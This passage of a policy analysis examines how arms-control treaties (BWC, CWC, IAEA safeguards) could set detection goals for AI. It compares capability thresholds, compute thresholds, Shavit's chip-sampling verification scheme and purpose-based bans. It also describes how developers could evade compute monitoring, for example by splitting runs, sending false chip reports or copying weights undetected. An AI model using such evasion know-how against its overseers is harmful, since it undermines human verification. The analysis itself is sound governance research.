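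The reference task need not involve a weapon. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to set a value for U, and Anthropic reports no comparison teams working without the model. But the exercise suggests that evaluators could use lawful work to measure how much a model reduces a specialist's advantage.

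To set T, an international group could borrow SAGSI's method. Suppose, for illustration, that experts judged a prepared group would need at least four months to get from access to harm. SAGSI's factor of one to three would then allow between four months and a year for detection. Anthropic's three-to-six-month reports would meet a one-year limit but not always a four-month one. A real estimate would differ between someone who uses a filtered product and someone who holds the weights.

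P and T also depend on each other. Suppose each round of tests independently has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous ability. Evaluators would have a 75 per cent chance of finding it after two rounds and about 94 per cent after four, so they would need four rounds to reach the 90 per cent that the IAEA calls high. If they ran a round every six months, the fourth would come a year and a half after the first. Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, since a test that misses an ability once may well miss it again. Repeating the same test would therefore help less than in this example, and evaluators would do better to vary their methods.

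The false-alarm probability, F, matters because false alarms would hinder useful science. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved laboratories partly because its main model refuses more of the questions whose answers could be used either for medicine or to cause harm. Without a limit on F, an evaluator could also meet a goal for a high detection probability, P, by declaring every model dangerous.

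### Who is asking for common thresholds

Some of the support comes from developers. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all leading developers and decided whose arguments for safety were adequate, with countries aligning their standards. But it asks for strong arguments rather than a numerical goal. Its own rules require an outside review of a risk report in two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out important information. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, requests a review. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself require one.

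Researchers who study risk thresholds want capability thresholds to be based on explicit probabilities. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* (2024), which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, checked the company's thresholds at the time against maximum yearly probabilities ranging from 0.01 per cent down to 0.00000001 per cent. It concluded that Anthropic was probably accepting more risk than those maximums allow, and criticised its use of relative standards, such as keeping misuse risk close to the level without AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice. This method could be used to choose U if someone can estimate how a given rise in capability changes the risk.

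Governments and campaigners have asked for less detailed international thresholds and red lines. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Chinese and Western scientists made the closest link to the existing treaties in a statement they signed in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed a red line against AI systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the BWC or the CWC, but they gave no figure for "substantially".

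None of these groups asks the parties to the BWC or the CWC to adopt a capability threshold as a detection goal, and no named advocate of that exact proposal has been found. It isn't possible to tell from the academic literature whether one exists. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but excluded those that argue for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. Hatz also defends a looser use of the analogy than copying institutions, arguing that a nuclear method that fails for AI can still help identify the difference that made it fail.

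An advocate would face a different task under each treaty. The CWC's inspectorate, the OPCW, employs people who know chemical plants, and it would have to train them to test software or hire others who can. Because the BWC has no inspectorate, its parties would have to decide who should meet the goal before they could usefully argue about the number.

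## The case for counting computing power instead

Under a capability threshold, inspectors have to find out what a model can do. Supporters of a compute threshold would instead have them count the specialised chips used to train the model and the arithmetic those chips perform. In several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed, the supply chain for these chips has the role that plutonium and enriched uranium have in nuclear controls.

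### What chips share with plutonium

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Training a large model takes a lot of hardware and electricity, so it is hard to hide. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, as the United States has tried to do with China since 2022. Computation also comes in units that people can count.

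Very few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 makers, whereas many steps in producing AI chips depend on one to three companies.

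Counting compute can also warn regulators about a model before it exists, because a developer has to reserve chips well before a large training run. EU lawmakers gave this reason for requiring early notice, in a passage of the AI Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

Chips are also like nuclear material in that inspectors can't easily tell legitimate uses from harmful ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that someone watching the building couldn't easily tell which was happening. The IAEA deals with this problem by checking for missing material, but a chip's owner can train a forbidden model without removing the chip from its rack. Inspectors therefore need a record of what the chips did as well as a list of where they are.

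### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Developers can estimate a training total from the model's design or from the hardware:

- operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens (the short pieces of text that the model learns from);
- operations ≈ number of chips × running time × top speed × share of top speed achieved.

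By the first method, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. For the second method, Shavit puts the top speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, at 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

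Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reports that EU guidance requires either kind of estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent. That is much less precise than the 1 per cent error the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant. But Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a 30 per cent error equals little more than two months of growth.

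Deciding which compute to include is harder. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute used to make all 100 counts. Safety testing doesn't count, and neither does making artificial data that anyone can download. The Commission thought a complete list was impossible because methods change so quickly.

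A finished calculation leaves no material for inspectors to weigh, so regulators have only the developer's figure for how much compute it used. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the United States or Britain.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | In force |
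| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |
| US executive order of 2023, general line | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, biological line | 10^23 | The same reports | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its line has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The provider can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can put a model below the line in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also uses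 a lower line of 10^23, but only to help decide whether a model that produces language or images counts as general-purpose.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons.

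President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. The drafters set the biological threshold 1,000 times lower, acknowledging that a specialised model might be dangerous even if trained with much less computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and California have no separate threshold for biological models.

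All these numbers are thresholds for declaration or precautions. A company may train a model of any size, and no inspectorate is responsible for finding training runs that a company failed to declare.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system to give inspectors that task. At random moments, about once every ten days in his examples, software built into the chip pauses the chip's work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. If the moments were predictable, a cheating owner could load harmless weights just beforehand. The software also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact data could produce. The owner stores the copy, and the hash goes into a record that the owner can't alter.

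In the second step, inspectors choose chips at random from a register that tracks each one from the factory to its current owner. They check each serial number to make sure the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip, then read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the data centre can send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

The developer must then show what training produced each fingerprint by providing a transcript that contains the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors pick a few stretches, retrain from one saved version to the next, and check whether the results nearly match. They do this on a sealed group of computers that both sides trust, which keeps the developer's data secret. Once they accept the transcript,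 they can work out how much compute the run used, examine the data, and test the finished model. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which is harsher than paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, but both put the burden of explanation on the party being inspected.

The last step, checking the transcripts, is the least secure. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods of doing this, and Shavit leaves finding a reliable method as an open problem. He also had no way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features.

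Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms suggests that a treaty-grade system is years away. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread to enough chips.

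### How many chips to inspect

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run would need 1,000 of them. The IAEA's formula for sampling cans of plutonium also works here, with the 1,000 chips in place of the empty cans. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run must sample 230 chips, or 0.23 per cent, compared with 88 of 200 cans, or 44 per cent, in the earlier plutonium example. The share is smaller because the run would leave evidence on so many chips.

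This assumes that every chip in the run holds a trace of it. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 per cent will have none after 30 days, which raises the required sample to 242. Traces from early in a run also don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit.

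The sample grows quickly as the forbidden run shrinks:

| Chips in the forbidden run, out of 100,000 | Chips to sample for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,277 |
| 10 | 20,568 |

Shavit also estimated the work of inspecting chips worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and ten million may be too few. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a single training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent.

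The scheme has a counterpart to each of the four quantities that SAGSI chose. The amount is the size of the forbidden run, the detection time is 30 days and the detection probability is 90 per cent. The false alarm probability is the chance of rejecting an honest transcript, though Shavit gives it only a symbol and no value. Developers' capability thresholds don't come with such a complete set of quantities, which is probably the best argument for using compute as a detection goal. Detecting a run 30 days after it ends may be too late if someone has already copied the weights, but inspectors could set the goal at a fraction of the compute limit and try to catch the run while it is still going.

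### A "significant quantity" of compute

In *Case Study*, von Knebel examines what AI standards could learn from IAEA safeguards and calls compute the closest analogue to nuclear material. He suggests that developers might be exempt if they use less than a "significant quantity" of compute, an amount he leaves "to be determined".

The IAEA uses the term for an inspection standard, but von Knebel uses it for a declaration threshold, which would decide whom the rules cover. He also suggests that a developer might be in breach if it used more compute than it had declared, by some set percentage. This is closer to nuclear accountancy, since the excess would be roughly equivalent to material unaccounted for, provided that someone could measure the compute independently.

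In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage applies the nuclear model more literally. In his version, inspectors would visit the biggest data centres to check that chips weren't going missing and that nobody was taking model weights out on a memory stick. They would also audit the AI systems there.

The most detailed set of limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

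- no training run above 10^24 operations;
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- no group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The upper line would be a legal limit, unlike the thresholds now in force, and it is a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so repeating that training would be illegal.

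*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the hardware, so that chips stop when a run reaches its permitted total. It also proposes a worldwide chip register and limits on production.

Supporters disagree about how much inspectors can check remotely. Uppsala University (2026) draws on the record of arms control, where international agencies have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. It recommends continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backup. Shavit thinks remote reports might deter most companies but not a government, which could take its own chips apart and make them send false reports.

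More checking also has drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. It argues that closer inspection may expose strategic secrets, while steps to protect those secrets leave doubts that opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more inspection. Shavit's sealed computers are meant to avoid this trade-off, but both governments would have to trust the computers.

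### Better methods and smaller runs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a legislator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering the threshold. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26. For biological and chemical weapons, lowering the threshold makes more sense, because a model that can help a novice build one remains dangerous when larger models appear.

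The EU anticipated the problem in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which provides for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and supplementing it with capability tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revising the number whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than before. This is a reasonable way to keep a threshold current, but regulators would still have to measure capability, which counting compute was meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which no one can detect by counting chips.

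Developers could also split a run among several sites or companies. Shavit proposes treating all monitored chips as one pool and sampling from the whole, which works if every chip is on the register. A developer might instead report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. But ordinary fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so inspectors would have to add the new computation to the model's earlier total.

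Small biological models are a more serious difficulty. Shavit concedes that a narrow ability often takes much less compute than a general one, and that his system doesn't cover small-scale training. According to his table, to catch every run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would have to examine 2.43 million chips a year out of ten million H100s. That would take about 2,400 inspectors, nearly nine times the IAEA's number. The revoked American threshold for biological models was even lower, at 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach it in about ten weeks, and Scher and colleagues would allow that many outside monitored sites. Their agreement would require approval for such a run, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing an undeclared one.

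Fine-tuning a general model on biological data can take less computing power than training a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a modifier could therefore use about 3.3 × 10^24 operations without taking on those duties, which is 33 times the former US threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

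Even for large models, the compute total is a poor guide to biological or chemical danger. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, and therefore the same training compute, yet one refuses far fewer hazardous questions than the other. Two models of equal size may also differ because one developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Shavit replies that compute need not be the only test, since inspectors with a verified transcript can also examine the data and try out the model. The EU similarly uses its threshold to select models for closer assessment. This makes sense for general-purpose models, because the largest tend to be the most capable, but a small model trained only on biological sequences would never trigger the assessment.

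## The case for judging purpose without a capability number

People who oppose adding a capability number to the treaties start from the fact that a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model would be illegal however little computation went into training the model. Under the general purpose criterion, the ban already covers any weapon that an AI system could help someone make, and it sets no figure for anyone to stay below.

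The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical suits this view well. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes all chemicals whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The definition therefore covers a poison newly designed by an AI system. Article I also forbids states to assist anyone, in any way, with an activity the treaty prohibits.

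The BWC is just as flexible. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli. No earlier list of dangerous organisms could have named them. Article I lets a state keep such viruses for medicine but forbids it to keep any virus as a weapon, so the treaty did not need to be amended.

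Lewis thinks calls for a new international agreement on AI and biological weapons ignore political reality, and he would rather ask how to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC. Governments are especially likely to manoeuvre over thresholds. He writes that in talks on conventional arms, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A government negotiating over AI could likewise argue for a threshold just above its own companies' best models.

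### What the tonnages in the chemical treaty do

The CWC is a good test of this view because it combines a ban based on purpose with a long list of numbers. A state may hold the chemicals in Schedule 1, which have little or no peaceful use, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities strictly limited to what those purposes justify. It must also never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in any year. A state with 900 kilograms of nerve agent for protective research would be under the ceiling but could still be in breach, because it would have to show that the research needed that much.

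Most of the treaty's other numbers determine which plants must report and which may be routinely inspected. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. The amounts below are annual.

| Chemical | A site must declare above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 100 g | 100 g |
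| Schedule 2, part A, specially marked | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the convention, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and less than seven times for Schedule 3. For most unlisted organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same. India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, nevertheless tells companies that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds.

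The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers quantities below all of these figures. A laboratory that makes 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research does not have to declare it, but a government that made the same amount for an assassination would violate Article I. In the version that the Parliament of Canada publishes, the schedules open with a statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

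The annex also sets no detection goals, but it does limit how often inspectors may come. For Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted chemicals, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites. If it had 1,000 sites, all equally likely to be chosen, a plant secretly making a weapon would have a 2 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about an 18 per cent chance over ten years, and the IAEA's planners would call even that low.

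Inspectors have to judge purpose directly at plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. At smaller Schedule 1 facilities, they must check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. At Schedule 2 plants, they can examine the records, and the operator must declare what the chemical is for and what kinds of product it goes into.

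Any party to the convention can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The request must describe the suspected breach but doesn't have to allege any particular quantity, and the inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. This procedure best fits a ban defined by purpose. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first two decades, probably because accusing another state is diplomatically risky and a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

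### The Novichok agents

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the same agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

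No Novichok was in the schedules at the time, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, had revealed the agents' existence in 1992, before the CWC opened for signature. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, after one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW, 27 months after the attack and 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

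The ban itself had no such delay, because a Novichok meant for killing was a chemical weapon under Article II from the day the convention took effect in 1997. Article III required every state that owned one to declare it within 30 days of joining, whether or not the chemical was in a schedule. Britain could therefore treat the attack as a use of chemical weapons immediately, and no government could object that the substance wasn't in the schedules.

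But the absence of Novichoks from Schedule 1 until June 2020 did affect inspections. The annex tells inspectors at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals to look in particular for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which did not then include Novichoks. The one-tonne ceiling and the reporting rules for Schedule 1 did not apply to Novichoks either. The purpose criterion worked well for identifying violations afterwards, but the routine checks meant to find them earlier relied on an outdated list. An AI rule based on purpose alone would probably have the same strength and weakness.

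### Why the biological treaty never acquired numbers

The BWC also bans weapons on the basis of purpose, but it has never had inspectors, declaration thresholds or a list with legal force. Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a conference report by Richard Guthrie, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

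That is hard to separate from other causes. Lewis argues that biological weapons are unpredictable and as likely to infect the attacker as the target, which gives armies a reason to avoid them whatever the law says. The ban also failed badly in the Soviet Union, one of the countries that mattered most, which helped to draft the BWC and then ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A threshold in the treaty wouldn't have revealed it, because there were no inspectors to apply the threshold.

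In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible ways of verifying the ban from a scientific and technical standpoint. In four meetings in 1992 and 1993, VEREX assessed 21 measures, including declarations, remote sensing, sampling and continuous monitoring by inspectors. It found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful. Part of its task was to ask whether each measure could tell permitted work from prohibited work. Nuclear inspectors had been able to use missing material as a proxy for intent when making that distinction.

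A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. Its mandate expressly allowed it to consider lists of agents and threshold quantities where they would help with particular measures. Russia pressed for definitions and threshold quantities. Many Western delegations resisted, fearing that a threshold would narrow Article I and that governments would treat any smaller stock as lawful.

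Under the draft protocol's main triggers, a state would have declared its biodefence programmes, its laboratories with the highest levels of containment, its work on listed agents, and certain production sites. Most of these triggers concern what a site does or how it is built, which is easier to check than a quantity of bacteria, but they also catch many innocent sites. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in earlier efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also grow organisms for weapons.

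In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also doubted that the traditional approach to arms control, which had worked for other weapons, could work for biological ones. The talks collapsed soon afterwards. The collapse doesn't prove that the delegations who opposed quantities were right, because quantities were only one of many disputes. Mahley objected to the whole system of declarations and visits, so his objection would have applied even to a protocol without thresholds.

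### What a weight means for something that grows

The technical objection to quantities is that living organisms reproduce. A person who takes 8 grams of plutonium, a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity, has to do it a thousand times to collect one SQ. A person who takes a thousandth of a bacterial stock can let it multiply. If the stock doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to replace the missing amount is:

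time = doubling time × log₂(amount wanted ÷ amount taken)

If an organism doubled every hour, someone with a thousandth of the amount they wanted would need about ten hours to grow the rest, and someone with a millionth would need about twenty. Making the inspectors' detection goal a thousand times stricter would therefore delay a diverter by about ten hours. Plutonium doesn't grow, so the same change would force a diverter to carry out a thousand times as many undetected thefts.

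Reproduction also makes material accounting unreliable, because inspectors would have to count growth as a receipt when they calculate the material unaccounted for. Growth in a working culture could be many times larger than the opening stock, and nobody could measure it nearly well enough to notice a missing vial. A laboratory could give away a sample and regrow its full stock the same day. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature or in sick people and animals, so a weapons programme could begin with material that no laboratory had ever recorded.

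Toxins show that biological agents are hard to regulate by weight because they reproduce. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and the BWC bans them as weapons, but they don't reproduce once separated from the organism. The CWC can therefore regulate some of them by weight. Saxitoxin, which causes shellfish poisoning, is a Schedule 1 chemical and falls under the one-tonne ceiling. Governments normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days before they send a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Since 1999, an exception based on both quantity and purpose has let them give notice on the day if they are sending up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.

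Growing bacteria takes equipment and nutrients, which inspectors can count. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial nutrient mixture, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq couldn't account for much of it. In July 1995, after months of questions about the discrepancy, Iraq admitted to producing biological agents for weapons.

The inspections in Iraq are probably the best evidence that purpose can be judged without a fixed threshold. The inspectors had no significant quantity for nutrient. They compared the amount with Iraq's stated use for it, found that the two didn't match, and made Iraq explain. But they also had import records and exceptional powers from the Security Council, neither of which the Biological Weapons Convention provides.

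### The working group in late 2026

The BWC's parties returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

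The draft would create another open-ended group to discuss verification, but it would not set up inspections. Delegates still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangement could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. They settled most of the paragraphs on what the group might discuss by borrowing the language of Article I, so the new talks would start from the same purpose-based ban as the old ones. The CBW Events account of the disputes mentions no threshold for organisms or AI models.

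The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the session by citing the new AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them. One possible response in the draft is a scientific advisory mechanism. Its review group would report to the parties every year, and the mechanism could set up temporary groups on particular topics. The mechanism could tell governments that AI models had begun to help weapon-makers without anyone first agreeing on a capability number. But it would have no right to test a model, and developers would have no duty to answer its questions.

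Even this modest plan could fail. The group works by consensus, agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody until the whole text is adopted, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December the process "risks imploding". The next review conferences are in 2027 and 2032. An approach that depends on judgement needs an institution to make the judgements, and the BWC's parties have been trying to build one for more than thirty years.

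### Whether a number becomes a permission

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried in 1978 that people would read goal quantities as "tolerable diversion quantities", and delegates in the Biological Weapons Convention's Ad Hoc Group had a similar worry about quantities of biological agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) addresses the legal part of this worry. A state must meet all four of the treaty's conditions for Schedule 1 chemicals, so staying under the one-tonne ceiling does not by itself make the chemicals legal. Drafters could write an AI threshold the same way and open with a sentence, like the one in the CWC's schedules, saying that the threshold does not define a biological or chemical weapon.

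However carefully a threshold is drafted, it can affect how people behave near it. A company that makes 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at one site avoids a site declaration that it would have to make at 31 tonnes, and it may plan its production accordingly. That is lawful and usually harmless. The more serious effect is on inspectors, who can make only a limited number of visits and tend to focus them on listed chemicals. The Novichoks were never permitted, but for more than two decades inspectors gave them less routine attention than older nerve agents that were on the list. A capability threshold for AI could have the same effect if evaluators stopped testing models below it.

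Leaving out the number also has a drawback, because whoever judges purpose then has less information. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Lewis describes the attack as a mistake based on satellite images and nearby soil samples that had seemed to show the plant was involved in making biological weapons, though the American claim at the time was about an ingredient for a nerve agent. The intelligence analysts were judging purpose from a distance, without the operator's records or an agreed procedure for asking questions. Inspectors with both might have reached a different conclusion, and a number could have been grounds for an inspection.

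For AI, the larger problem is that the general purpose criterion depends on the purpose of whoever holds the item. A company that releases a model to help people study biology has a peaceful purpose, even if a stranger could also use the model to learn how to make a weapon. A government that knowingly supplied such help would break its promise not to assist. But the treaties do not specify whether unknowing help counts as assistance, and they don't require anyone to find out what a model can do before releasing it. An inspector can at least ask the owner of a tank of chlorine what it is for. A model, however, may have millions of users, most of whom have no hostile purpose when the developer decides to release it. An inspector can't yet judge the purpose of the few who will form one later.

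## Whether knowledge and software can be accounted for like material

Nuclear inspectors seldom have to judge a government's purpose, because they can check whether material is missing. A detection goal for AI would need something comparable to check. The candidates are a model's weights, the published knowledge it learned from, and the skill of the person using it. Hatz lists AI's digital, hard-to-detect nature among the common objections to the nuclear analogy, but each of the three differs from plutonium in its own way.

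### What makes plutonium countable

Accountancy depends on five properties of the material. Plutonium is conserved, so the amount in a sealed can stays the same apart from slow, predictable decay. It is scarce. It is hard to make, because a state needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It leaves physical traces, so the IAEA can work out how much is in a container from the heat it gives off, and inspectors can pick up microscopic particles from a workshop with a cotton swipe. Finally, plutonium that moves to one place is no longer in another, so the IAEA matches reported shipments with reported receipts. If a sender records 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, someone has to explain the 5-kilogram difference.

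| Property | Plutonium | Model weights | Published knowledge | A user's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved | Yes | No, anyone with access can copy them | No | No, people can teach it and can also lose it |
| Scarce | Yes | Only while the developer keeps them closed | No | Often |
| Hard to make | Yes | The first copy is, later ones are not | The discovery is, later copies are not | Yes, for each new person |
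| Leaves physical traces | Heat, radiation, particles | Few beyond computer logs | Almost none | None that an instrument can measure |
| Gone from one place when moved | Yes | No | No | Yes if the person moves, no if they teach |

Skill is more like plutonium than model weights are, because it belongs to particular people, who take years to acquire it and can be in only one place at a time. But nobody can weigh skill, and people keep it when they teach it to others.

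### A theft that removes nothing

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer keeps four copies of a model's weights. An employee secretly copies them onto a portable drive and takes the drive home. An auditor who applies the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) to the number of copies gets:

MUF = (4 + 0 − 0) − 4 = 0

If someone steals software by copying it, the original stays in place, so an auditor whose records list four copies will still find four. With plutonium, halving the standard error of measurement halves the smallest loss that accountancy can detect. No such improvement would reveal copying, because nothing is missing from the inventory.

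The stolen copy exists somewhere, so inspectors could look for it instead. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Suppose that the drive is one of 10,000 storage devices. Only one device holds a copy, so d in the IAEA's sampling formula is 1. For a 90 per cent chance of finding it, β is 0.1:

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1)) = 9,000

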